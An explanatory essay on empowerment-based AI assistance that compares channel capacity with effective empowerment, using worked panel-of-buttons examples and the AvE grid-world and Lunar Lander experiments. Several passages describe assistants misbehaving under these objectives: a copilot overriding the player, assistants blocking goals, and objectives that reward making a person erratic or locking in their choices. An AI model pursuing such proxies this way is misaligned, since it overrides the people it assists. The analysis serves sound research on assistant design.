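# Channel Capacity or the Person's Actual Behaviour: Two Ways to Measure Influence in Empowerment-Based Assistance

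## What it means to measure a person's influence

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence later states of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) with animals and robots in mind. They argued that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account are all good to have because each gives the agent more options. An agent that can score its own options can tell good situations from bad ones before anyone gives it a task.

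Researchers who build AI assistants later applied the measure to the person being helped. Their assistant, which might be a robot in a shared kitchen or a program that completes code, acts to raise that person's empowerment without having to work out what the person wants. The two main measures of the person's influence are the most influence that anyone in their position could have and the influence that their actual behaviour has. These can differ widely for the same person in the same place, and an assistant trained to raise one may behave quite differently from an assistant trained to raise the other.

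### The trouble with guessing goals

The more obvious plan for an assistant is to find out what the person wants and help them get it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual formal version of this plan. It uses the person's behaviour to infer their reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for what the person prefers. In 2000, Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for an agent whose behaviour is optimal. Even in that case, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward function of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives, which is sensible but only a heuristic.

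People do make mistakes, so the inference also needs an assumption that connects what a person wants with what they do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three that most algorithms rely on. The person may act optimally, or may maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, or may be Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better actions exponentially more often:

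P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here s is the current state of the world, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect, with later rewards discounted, if they take a now and act as well as possible afterwards. The coefficient β sets how reliably they pick the better action. For example, a panel might have eight buttons that each open the door to a different room, and the person might value the kitchen at 1 and the other rooms at 0. At β = 0 they press at random and open the kitchen one time in eight. At β = 1 they open it 28% of the time, at β = 3 about 74%, and at β = 5 about 95%.

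*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work that derives the Boltzmann-rational model by assuming that a person starts out indifferent between their options and has limited energy, characterised by β, for finding out which is best. But the model allows only random errors, which are rare when much is at stake. Real people also repeatedly misjudge the same things in the same direction.

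*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test how much that matters. Simulated people with various irrationalities acted in randomly generated decision problems and in a car environment, and the inference either used the correct type of irrationality or always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the effect of the irrationalities themselves. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead in a grid with one reward at the bottom and another at the top. They head for the bottom because the top is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann-rational person would take the same path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to that wrong conclusion. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people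 do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

Some wrong assumptions are harmless, and Skalse and Abate work out which. A wrong assumption is harmless when it would have predicted the person's real behaviour from another reward function that is equivalent to theirs for the purpose at hand, for instance one that ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order. A wrong guess at β is harmless in this sense. Someone with β = 3 who values the kitchen at 1 behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 who values it at 3, so the inference gets the person's ranking right and only the scale wrong. Mistaking a short-sighted person for a far-sighted one is not harmless in general. In a 2024 sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they ask how far behaviour may stray from the model before the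 error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold. They start from the same worry, that the real relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models.

A better model of human error would help, but behaviour alone cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. Suppose somebody presses the kitchen button every day at noon. Perhaps they want the kitchen and plan well. Perhaps they want nothing in particular and would press that button whatever the rewards were. Or perhaps they loathe the kitchen and plan so perversely that they always pick what they like least. Each of these pairs predicts the same presses, so no amount of watching will separate them.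 Nor does a preference for simple explanations, because the perverse pair takes about as much text to describe as the sensible one, and the pair with no wants takes less. (This part of the argument depends on the language in which one measures the length of a description, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their formal statements of it semi-formal.)

A wrong guess can lead to high regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy an assistant might follow has, under some reward function, at least half the worst possible regret. This does not make goals unknowable. People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. An algorithm would need its designer to supply those assumptions.

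*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen when an assistant guesses a person's goal wrongly. In its grid world, a simulated person heads straight for a goal, and an assistant that cannot see the goal moves the heavy blocks in the way. When the person started at the centre with a block on each side, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates got the person there in all 100 trials if the true goal was among them. The success rate fell to 55% if it was not, and to 50% if the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failed trials, a mistaken or unsure assistant pushed a block onto the goal, and the person stopped beside it and waited. The waiting gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing moved until the trial timed out. An assistant that instead maximised the number of distinct positions the person and the blocks could end up in succeeded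 every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.6 for goal inference with the right candidates. When the person started in a corner behind two blocks, goal inference with the wrong candidates still succeeded in 92% of trials. The experiment is small and its simulated person is very simple, but it shows how goal inference can fail, and that it outperforms the other method when the list of candidates is short and correct.

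An assistant could ask people about their goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), who work on coding assistants, object in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that questions interrupt the user and make the help a burden. Asking also presumes that the person has an answer, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people may not know their goals or may change them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and have their assistant form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. This assistant still relies on assumptions about people, because it needs a model of how a person would behave for each goal they might hold.

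In an assistance game, the assistant and the person work for the same reward, which only the person knows. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for that reward. Empowerment ignores the person's goals, but it is a good stand-in as long as more influence gets them more of what they want. That isn't always the case. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that a couple who have a child give up many of the places they could have gone on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that obstructs them for that reason.

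### States, actions and the channel

At each moment the world, including the person and the assistant, is in some state s. The person takes an action a_H and the assistant an action a_R, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) give the chance of each next state s′. The human policy π_H(a_H | s) is the probability that the person chooses each action in each state, and π_R(a_R | s) is the same for the assistant. This setup has no reward function for the person, but the assistant must observe the person's actions, a requirement that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists among the main limitations of its method.

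Now hold the assistant's behaviour fixed and average over what it might do:

p(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_R(a_R | s) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over a_R

The result is a rule that gives the probability of each later state for each action the person might take. Information theorists call such a rule a channel because it is like a telephone line, where the signal that comes out may differ from the one that went in. Here the person's action is the signal that goes in, and the later state is the signal that comes out.

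In the panel example, the starting state is the person in the hallway with all eight doors shut, and the later state is whichever room is open. The assistant controls the locks. If it leaves them alone, the channel is a table with eight rows, one per button, and each row assigns probability 1 to its own room. If the assistant bolts six of the doors, those six rows change to "hallway, nothing open". If it opens the kitchen whatever the person presses, all eight rows become identical. The person then reaches the kitchen every time but has no influence over which room opens. Du and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction between carrying a person down a blocked hallway and clearing the hallway so that they can walk.

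### Influence in bits

To put a number on the panel one needs two quantities from information theory, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out in an introduction to the field. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Two equally likely rooms have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely rooms have 3 bits. A room that opens three times in four, with one alternative, gives 0.81 bits, since one can usually guess right. Mutual information is the drop in entropy when one learns something else. For the person's action A and the later state S′,

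I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the room that remains, on average, once one knows which button the person pressed.

If a person uses two of the eight buttons, the kitchen's and the study's, equally often, an onlooker is unsure between two rooms before each press, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the onlooker sees which button was pressed, they know the room for certain, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the wiring is faulty and one press in ten opens the other of the two rooms, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the press and the person's influence falls to 0.53 bits. If every press opens one of the eight rooms at random, uncertainty about the room is at its maximum of 3 bits, but the mutual information is zero because knowing the button removes none of that uncertainty.

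Mutual information is symmetric, as Klyubin and colleagues observe, and on its own it measures correlation whether or not there is any influence. Suppose the panel of buttons for opening the kitchen and the study is dead. A timer opens the kitchen at noon and the study at six, and the person habitually presses the kitchen button at noon and the study button at six. Over the whole day, buttons and rooms match perfectly, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The remedy is to compute it separately for each state, with the time of day as part of the state. At noon the person always presses the same button and the same door always opens, so the mutual information is zero, as it should be for a dead panel.

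The other caution concerns what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues remark that turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if one also records which hand moved. They counted only the differences that the agent's own sensors can detect. In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a robot faces four doors, one too small for the person to pass through and two that lead to the same place. Opening all four would give the person no more influence than opening the right two. This problem does not arise with the panel, because its eight buttons are for eight different rooms, but in general the measured influence depends on what the designer chooses to record in the state.

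The person who uses two buttons scores 1 bit. Someone who pressed all eight equally often would score log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the highest possible score, because uncertainty about which of eight rooms will result cannot exceed 3 bits. Salge and colleagues show that whenever each action has a single certain outcome, the largest possible mutual information is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes within reach. This maximum is the panel's channel capacity, which Klyubin and colleagues named empowerment, and it depends only on the channel. The first person's score of 1 bit is, in its simplest one-step form, what *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls effective empowerment, which also depends on the person's habits.

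The two measures differ by 2 bits at this panel. The person may dislike the other six rooms, or may never have learned what the other six buttons do. What do we assume about this person when we use each measure, and what would an assistant do to increase it?

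## Influence as the best achievable: channel capacity

Channel capacity depends on the panel alone, yet it stands for what a person could do there. So it takes some kind of person for granted, and one can see which kind from the full definition. The definition covers several actions in a row, since most of what people want takes more than one press of a button. For a sequence of n actions that starts in state s and leads to state Sₙ, Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as

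E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions

Each complete sequence is a single input to the channel. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the sequences, including choosing at random.

Taking the maximum also gives the right answer for the dead panel whose timer happens to match the person's habits. Reaching capacity requires complete control over the input, so we have to imagine a person pressing buttons without regard to the clock. The match between buttons and rooms then disappears and the capacity is zero, even if the state leaves out the time of day.

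Another 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, describes an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits wherever it stands. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now also affect where the box ends up. If the agent cannot sense the box, being able to push it does not increase empowerment. The paper describes empowerment as potential, which "is in general different from the actual change the agent inflicts".

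### Finding the maximum

On the grid, every sequence has one certain outcome, so one only has to count the distinct outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, one has to search for the best distribution, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Suppose that only two buttons on the panel work. The kitchen button always opens the kitchen. The study button has a loose wire, and opens the study half the time and the kitchen the other half. Let p(a) be the current guess at the best distribution, starting with both buttons equally likely. The algorithm repeats two steps. The first works out how confidently an onlooker who sees only the open room could name the button:

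q(a | s′) = p(a) · P(s′ | a) / Σ p(b) · P(s′ | b), summed over all buttons b

The second makes each button's new probability proportional to a geometric average of that confidence over the rooms the button may open:

new p(a) ∝ 2^(Σ P(s′ | a) · log₂ q(a | s′)), summed over s′

If both buttons are pressed equally often, an onlooker who sees the kitchen open assigns a probability of 2/3 to the kitchen button and 1/3 to the study button. Only the study button can open the study, so an onlooker who sees the study open assigns it a probability of 1. The kitchen button always opens the kitchen, so its weight is 2/3 = 0.667. The study button opens each room half the time, so its weight is √(1/3 × 1) = 0.577. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new pressing probabilities of 0.536 for the kitchen button and 0.464 for the study button. In the second round, an onlooker who sees the kitchen open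 assigns 0.698 to the kitchen button and 0.302 to the study button. The weights are then 0.698 and √0.302 = 0.550, and the pressing probabilities become 0.559 and 0.441.

| Round | Kitchen button | Study button | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.311 bits |
| After one round | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.317 bits |
| After two rounds | 55.9% | 44.1% | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 60% | 40% | 0.322 bits |

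The capacity is the most influence the person can achieve. To achieve it, they press the faulty button less often, because its results are harder to trace back to it. They still press it sometimes, since a person who only ever pressed the kitchen button would have no influence on which room opens.

Each action sequence needs its own entry in the table, so the table grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences. Du and colleagues note that the algorithm does not scale to long horizons or to large sets of states and actions, which affected how they ran their own experiments.

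### The person that capacity assumes

The capacity is 0.322 bits whatever the person at the panel does. Pressing the two buttons in a 60:40 ratio achieves it, but the figure is the same for someone who likes only the study and presses the study button every time, and for someone who dislikes both rooms and never touches the panel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, state that the capacity-achieving distribution is a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the human will do. Klyubin and colleagues suggest reading it as the way an agent should act, but only if the agent aims to get as much information as possible from its actions into its sensors. People seldom have that aim.

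A person would still need particular abilities to reach this score. They would have to know what every button does, including the effect of the loose wire, because the maximisation uses the whole channel. They would have to be able to carry out any of the ten million sequences without error. They would also have to randomise. In a simple case, the randomness can represent the assistant's ignorance of what the person wants, which makes it seem a less odd requirement for a competent person. With eight working buttons, an assistant that thinks the person is equally likely to want any of the eight rooms would expect them to press each button with equal probability.

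An advantage of channel capacity is that the assistant needs no model of the person. It will not let a fire exit jam merely because the person has never used it. The disadvantage is that capacity does not distinguish a button the person understands from one they don't. If the person has never learned what six of the eight buttons do, an assistant could help a good deal by labelling them, but the labels would not change the channel, so its capacity would stay the same. Capacity also ignores whether anybody wants the outcomes, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which it favours a board of switches that serves none of the person's goals.

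### Fixed scripts and feedback

In the definition above, the person commits to the whole sequence of actions before taking the first step. Researchers call this open-loop empowerment. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what has happened so far.

Open-loop empowerment can leave out all of a person's influence. Suppose a light above the panel turns red or green at random as the person walks towards it. When it is red, the left button opens the kitchen and the right button opens the study, and when it is green, they swap. The final state records only which room is open. A person who chooses a button before seeing the light gets the kitchen half the time, whichever button they choose, so open-loop empowerment is zero. A person who looks at the light first can open whichever room they like, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment.

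Measuring closed-loop influence needs some care, because actions now respond to states as well as causing them. Someone who always wants the kitchen will press left on red and right on green. Their presses match the light perfectly, and ordinary mutual information between the presses and the course of events is 1 bit, though they had no influence over the light. Directed information avoids this by going through the events in order:

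I(A → S | s) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₁, …, S_{t−1}, s), summed over t from 1 to T

Each term measures how much the actions up to time t add to one's knowledge of the state at time t, given the earlier states. An action therefore gets no credit for a state that came before it. For the kitchen-lover the sum is zero, because the presses don't help predict the light, and knowing the light is enough to know both the press and the room. If the person instead picks a room at random each time, the sum is 1 bit, which is the maximum here.

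Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990, and *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces its origins to Marko's work in the 1960s. Information theorists mainly use it to study the capacity of channels with feedback. Capdepuy later applied it to empowerment and, as Salge and colleagues report, gave an example in which feedback increases the score. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats the directed-information form as the proper starting point. That version, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents alongside the older ones, takes the maximum over a chosen set of agents. The choice of set matters a great deal, because if it contains a single agent, there is nothing to maximise and the score is that agent's own influence.

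Open-loop scores can also lead an agent to the wrong place. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world in which an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions from the centre is more likely to be reset the longer the sequence is. The open-loop score therefore peaks inside a corridor in one corner, whereas agents that can react to the current state do best to stay at the centre.

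Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, found the same kind of error on a narrow bridge. The bridge is three steps long, has water on both sides, and joins a small area to a large one. Falling in permanently ends the agent's influence. On each step the wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Fixed action sequences often end in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops toward the middle of the bridge, and an agent that moves toward higher scores never crosses. When the imagined agent can correct for the wind, the score rises steadily from the near side to the far side. The two scores are equal without wind and differ more as the wind gets stronger. An assistant that used open-loop scores for a person would undervalue every place where people manage by reacting to what happens, and might well keep the person from crossing such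 a bridge.

Process empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the final state and the combination of actions and intermediate states. Tiomkin and colleagues chose it partly because a variant of Blahut–Arimoto can compute it. They acknowledge that it includes the influence of noise along the way as well as that of the agent's actions. Suppose all the buttons are dead, and the light shows which of two rooms, chosen at random, is about to open. The light predicts the room perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the person can do nothing.

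Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the capacity in directed information, which is zero in that case. Their version measures influence over the entire course of events and is never lower than the open-loop score for the final state. It can overstate influence in a different way, because it counts two routes to the same room as different outcomes.

### From the robot's options to the person's

Klyubin and colleagues scored an agent's own options. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that a robot should look after a person's options too. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves as far as the first two duties allow. Salge and Polani point out that robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", which even lawyers argue over, and suggest using scores instead. The robot's own empowerment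 replaces self-preservation, the person's empowerment replaces the duty to protect them, and the influence of the person's actions on the robot replaces obedience.

The link between empowerment and safety comes from the observation in the 2005 work that once an agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that keeps the person's empowerment high will therefore tend to keep the person alive, without any definition of harm. Salge and Polani also cite Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), whose study indicated that people in a control task associate low empowerment with frustration and perform better when it is high. Salge and Polani's own scenarios were proofs of principle. They did not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated safety and obedience as secondary to the robot's main job.

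Du and colleagues put the idea in front of real users with AvE, short for "Assistance via Empowerment". Their assistant learns by trial and error to maximise

R = R_original + c · E(person's state)

where R_original covers the ordinary requirements of the task, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment. They define E as open-loop channel capacity. In the experiments, though, they calculated something simpler.

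### AvE in practice

In the grid world with the heavy blocks, the assistant sampled 1,000 possible sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different endings. If each sequence always leads to the same ending and the sample reaches every possible ending, this logarithm is the capacity. The second experiment used a landing game with continuous positions, where counting endings makes no sense because nearly every one is different. The researchers instead simulated ten sequences of random actions from the current state and took the variance of the final positions. This calculation does not search for the best way of acting, so it models a person who acts at random.

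Variance roughly reflects how uncertain the outcome is, but unlike capacity, it does not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so a panel that opened rooms at random could still score well. Variance also increases with the distance between outcomes. A person who can reach any of eleven points spaced one metre apart along a line has 3.46 bits of empowerment, and the variance of their position, if all points are equally likely, is 10. If they can reach only the two end points, their empowerment falls to 1 bit, but the variance rises to 25.

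The reviewers of Du and colleagues' paper saw the first problem. One of them compared using a pedestrian crossing, which almost certainly gets a person to the other side of the road, with jaywalking, which has many possible outcomes. An assistant that scored these options by the variety of their outcomes might steer a wheelchair user towards jaywalking. Du and colleagues accepted the point, and they acknowledge in the published paper that the proxy assumes the same amount of noise everywhere and can go wrong when some states are noisier than others. The proxy also assumes that the noise is small compared with the effects of the person's actions. Most reviewers supported publication, but one thought it "strong" to call the work an application of empowerment, given how far the proxy is from the original definition.

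In the grid world, where the proxy can be compared directly with the count of endings, it did fairly well. When the person started in the centre, both measures succeeded every time, but the proxy took 6.7 steps on average and the count took 4.8. An assistant that knew the goal took 1.9. When the person started in a corner, the proxy succeeded in 99% of trials and took 8.8 steps, compared with 5.2 for the count. In the failed trials, the assistant had blocked the goal, as it had with goal inference. Both measures assumed that the person might move in any open direction, but the simulated person always headed straight for the goal.

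Lunar Lander is hard for most people. The player steers a spacecraft with a main thruster and two side thrusters and must land it between two flags. In the experiment, a "copilot" shared the controls. It could see the craft and the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and it earned a reward for a successful landing. Du and colleagues trained copilots with and without a bonus for variance. They first tested the copilots with simulated pilots, each a good pilot impaired in a particular way, and counted the successful landings in 100 attempts.

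| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus made the most difference for the pilot that often took a wrong action, and almost none for the pilot that repeated its actions.

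Twenty people then played the game. After 25 practice attempts, each played 50 with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). Their ratings for having enough control were also higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. In their comments, players said the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters, which most of them could work with.

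The study is good evidence that this bonus helps people play this game. It is weaker evidence for channel capacity, which the copilot never computed. One reviewer complained that the paper drew conclusions about empowerment from an experiment on the proxy. Another pointed out that the copilot had a reward for landing and could guess the player's goal from recent inputs, so its help was partly goal-directed. The landing reward was also necessary. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the bonus and chose 0.001, because when the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing.

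## Influence under the person's own behaviour: effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proposes measuring influence using the person's actual habits. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what the person does and what happens later, when both the person and the assistant behave as they normally do. Channel capacity and the variance bonus in Lunar Lander do not use the real player's habits.

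The definition starts from a single moment. The person is in state s and chooses an action A_H in their usual way. Both parties then carry on as usual, and S⁺ is the state after a random number of steps K. The influence of the action is

I(A_H; S⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [ P(S⁺ | s, A_H) / P(S⁺ | s) ]

The numerator is the probability of the later state given the person's action, and the denominator is its probability when the action is unknown. If the action makes no difference, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero.

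The chance that K equals k is (1 − γ) · γ^(k−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5 the average wait is two steps, and at γ = 0.9 it is ten, so the designer sets a rough timescale instead of a fixed horizon. Effective empowerment adds up the influence at every moment of the interaction, with later moments counting for less:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(A_H; S⁺ | s_t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

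Because the assistant maximises the sum of scores over time, it can benefit from acting now to give the person more influence later, for example by moving a block that is not yet in the way. An assistant trained to maximise only the current step's score did far worse.

The random wait gives higher scores to actions with lasting effects. Suppose the person uses the kitchen and study buttons equally often, and the panel stops working after the first press, leaving the chosen room open permanently. The open room shows which button was pressed, however long the wait, so the first press scores 1 bit and the total is 1 bit. Now suppose the panel resets at every step and the person chooses afresh each time. At γ = 0.9, the observed state is the immediate result of the current press only one time in ten. The open room then matches that press 55% of the time, and the press scores 0.007 bits. The discounted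 total over all presses is 0.07 bits. The second person scores much less despite being able to change their mind at every step, so an assistant that maximised this score could raise it by making a person's first choice final.

### Why leave out the maximum?

One practical reason to drop the maximum is that an assistant can watch the person's current behaviour and its results, but has no samples of what would happen if the person behaved in a way that gave them more influence. If someone never presses six of the eight buttons, their history contains nothing about where those buttons lead. Computing capacity would require a model of the panel, or somebody to press the other buttons.

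*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also gives a reason to prefer effective empowerment that doesn't depend on ease of computation, which is that an assistant should give people influence through the behaviour they use. The researchers treat the person's current behaviour as the useful kind, and they want the assistant to help the person reach the states they desire, not every possible state. If someone uses only the kitchen and study buttons, the assistant gains nothing by keeping the other six working, but it loses the whole bit of effective empowerment if it lets the kitchen and study buttons both fail.

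This reasoning takes habits as evidence of what is useful to a person, which is a mild version of the assumption behind goal inference. It is reasonable for someone who knows the panel well and dislikes the other six rooms. It is a poor assumption for someone who never learned what the other buttons do, because the score then treats their ignorance as a preference. (The paper's theorem linking the score to the person's reward rests on further assumptions about how people choose.)

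*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between the two measures to Capdepuy's 2011 thesis, which used "potential empowerment" for the channel capacity and "actualised empowerment" for the influence under actual behaviour. The paper illustrates the distinction with a hiker. The top of a mountain has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down from it. Hikers exercise that influence when they set off down different trails, and give it up by doing so.

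Effective empowerment can never exceed the capacity of the same channel, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's own. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the one-step quantity "on-policy empowerment" and treats it as a lower bound on capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a matching inequality for sequences of events in which the person reacts to what they see. They also measured the gap in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes. Their simulated person was equally likely to want any of the five outcomes and always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted. This person's influence averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of the average capacity of 0.585 bits. The gap was small partly because the person might want any of the outcomes, whereas many buttons in a real building do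 things that nobody in particular wants.

Over longer horizons, the raw values of effective empowerment and channel capacity are not comparable. Each term in the effective empowerment sum concerns one action, so with five actions available, a term cannot exceed log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The agent on the endless grid had the same number of actions but a five-step capacity of 5.93 bits, because each whole sequence of actions counted as an input.

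### What a predictable person scores

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write the person's influence in terms of their actions:

I(A_H; S⁺ | s) = H(A_H | s) − H(A_H | S⁺, s)

The first term is an onlooker's uncertainty about what the person will do, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the onlooker sees the later state. The second term cannot be negative, so the score cannot exceed the first.

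A person who always presses the kitchen button scores 0 bits because the first term is zero, although the panel's capacity is 3 bits. The score stays at zero if the assistant disconnects the other seven buttons. It stays at zero even if the assistant bolts the kitchen, because the same press then always leads to the same empty hallway. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have no reason to help this person or to avoid harming them. Ellis and colleagues use the same bound in their coding assistant, which writes the text a person would predictably have written anyway.

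Now suppose that the world is deterministic and each action has its own outcome, as with eight working buttons. The later state then identifies the action, so the second term is zero and the score equals H(A_H | s), the randomness of the person's choices. The Boltzmann-rational people from earlier, who value the kitchen at 1 and the other rooms at 0, make the consequence plain:

| β | Opens the kitchen | Effective empowerment | Channel capacity |
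|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 3.00 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 | 28% | 2.88 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 74% | 1.55 bits | 3 bits |
| 5 | 95% | 0.39 bits | 3 bits |

The better these people are at getting what they want, the lower they score. They all want the same room, so pressing any other button is a mistake, and the score counts their mistakes as influence. An assistant might therefore gain by making a person more erratic. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising this kind of influence and pursuing a goal as opposites, because the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

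Variety can also come from changing wants. Someone who wants a different room each day, with all eight equally likely, and never makes a mistake also scores 3 bits. Here the score reflects something worth protecting, since they always reach the room they want. But they press each button one time in eight, as the person with β = 0 does, and the panel responds to both in the same way, so effective empowerment can't distinguish the two cases.

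The score also depends on what the observer already knows. If a person goes to the study on Mondays and the kitchen on Tuesdays, they score zero when the state includes the day of the week, because their choice is then certain. When the state leaves out the day, the same choices count as influence. Similarly, if eight people each always press a different button, each scores 0 bits individually, but an assistant that learned from all eight without recording who was at the panel would measure 3 bits. A designer can therefore give predictable people a positive score by recording less about them, but the score then describes a group or a stretch of time, not a person at a given moment.

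### Average, capacity and maximum

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a geometric picture of its measure. Each action that the person could take leads to its own probability distribution over later states, which we can call ρ_a. Averaging these distributions, each weighted by how often the person takes that action, gives the overall distribution ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how far one distribution is from another:

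D(ρ_a ‖ ρ) = Σ ρ_a(s⁺) · log₂ [ ρ_a(s⁺) / ρ(s⁺) ], summed over s⁺

The divergence D(ρ_a ‖ ρ) is zero when the two distributions are the same. Remark 3.1 of the paper equates the mutual information with the largest D(ρ_a ‖ ρ) over all actions, which is the distance from the average distribution ρ to the furthest reachable one.

That is not true for a general human policy. Grouping the terms of the definition by action gives

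I(A_H; S⁺ | s) = Σ π_H(a | s) · D(ρ_a ‖ ρ), summed over a

which is the average distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and it is usually smaller. Capacity falls between the two. It is at least the average, because the person's habits are one of the options in the maximisation. It is at most the maximum because of a classic result: capacity is what one gets by choosing a reference distribution so that the largest divergence from it is as small as possible. The person's own ρ is only one possible reference, so the largest divergence from ρ cannot be below capacity.

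The panel with the loose wire, where the study button opens the kitchen half the time, shows the order.

| Share of presses on the study button | Average divergence (effective empowerment) | Channel capacity | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0.322 bits | infinite |
| 10% | 0.186 bits | 0.322 bits | 1.198 bits |
| 40% | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |
| 50% | 0.311 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.415 bits |
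| 100% | 0 bits | 0.322 bits | 1 bit |

The three agree only at 40%, the capacity-achieving distribution. In the first row, the study never opens under the person's habits, so the outcome of pressing a button that could open it is infinitely far from their average outcome. The remark would therefore give unlimited influence to a person who never touches that button, while the definition would give them none.

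The remark holds for agents that choose their own behaviour to maximise mutual information. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analysed algorithms that do this to learn a set of skills before being given a task. They write mutual information as an average divergence. The maximum can replace the average only once the algorithm has chosen how often to use each skill, because it then gives no weight to any skill that lies closer to the average than another. An assistant can alter the channel, but the person decides how often to press each button and is seldom trying to maximise mutual information. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, define effective empowerment as the average divergence and use the maximum only for capacity.

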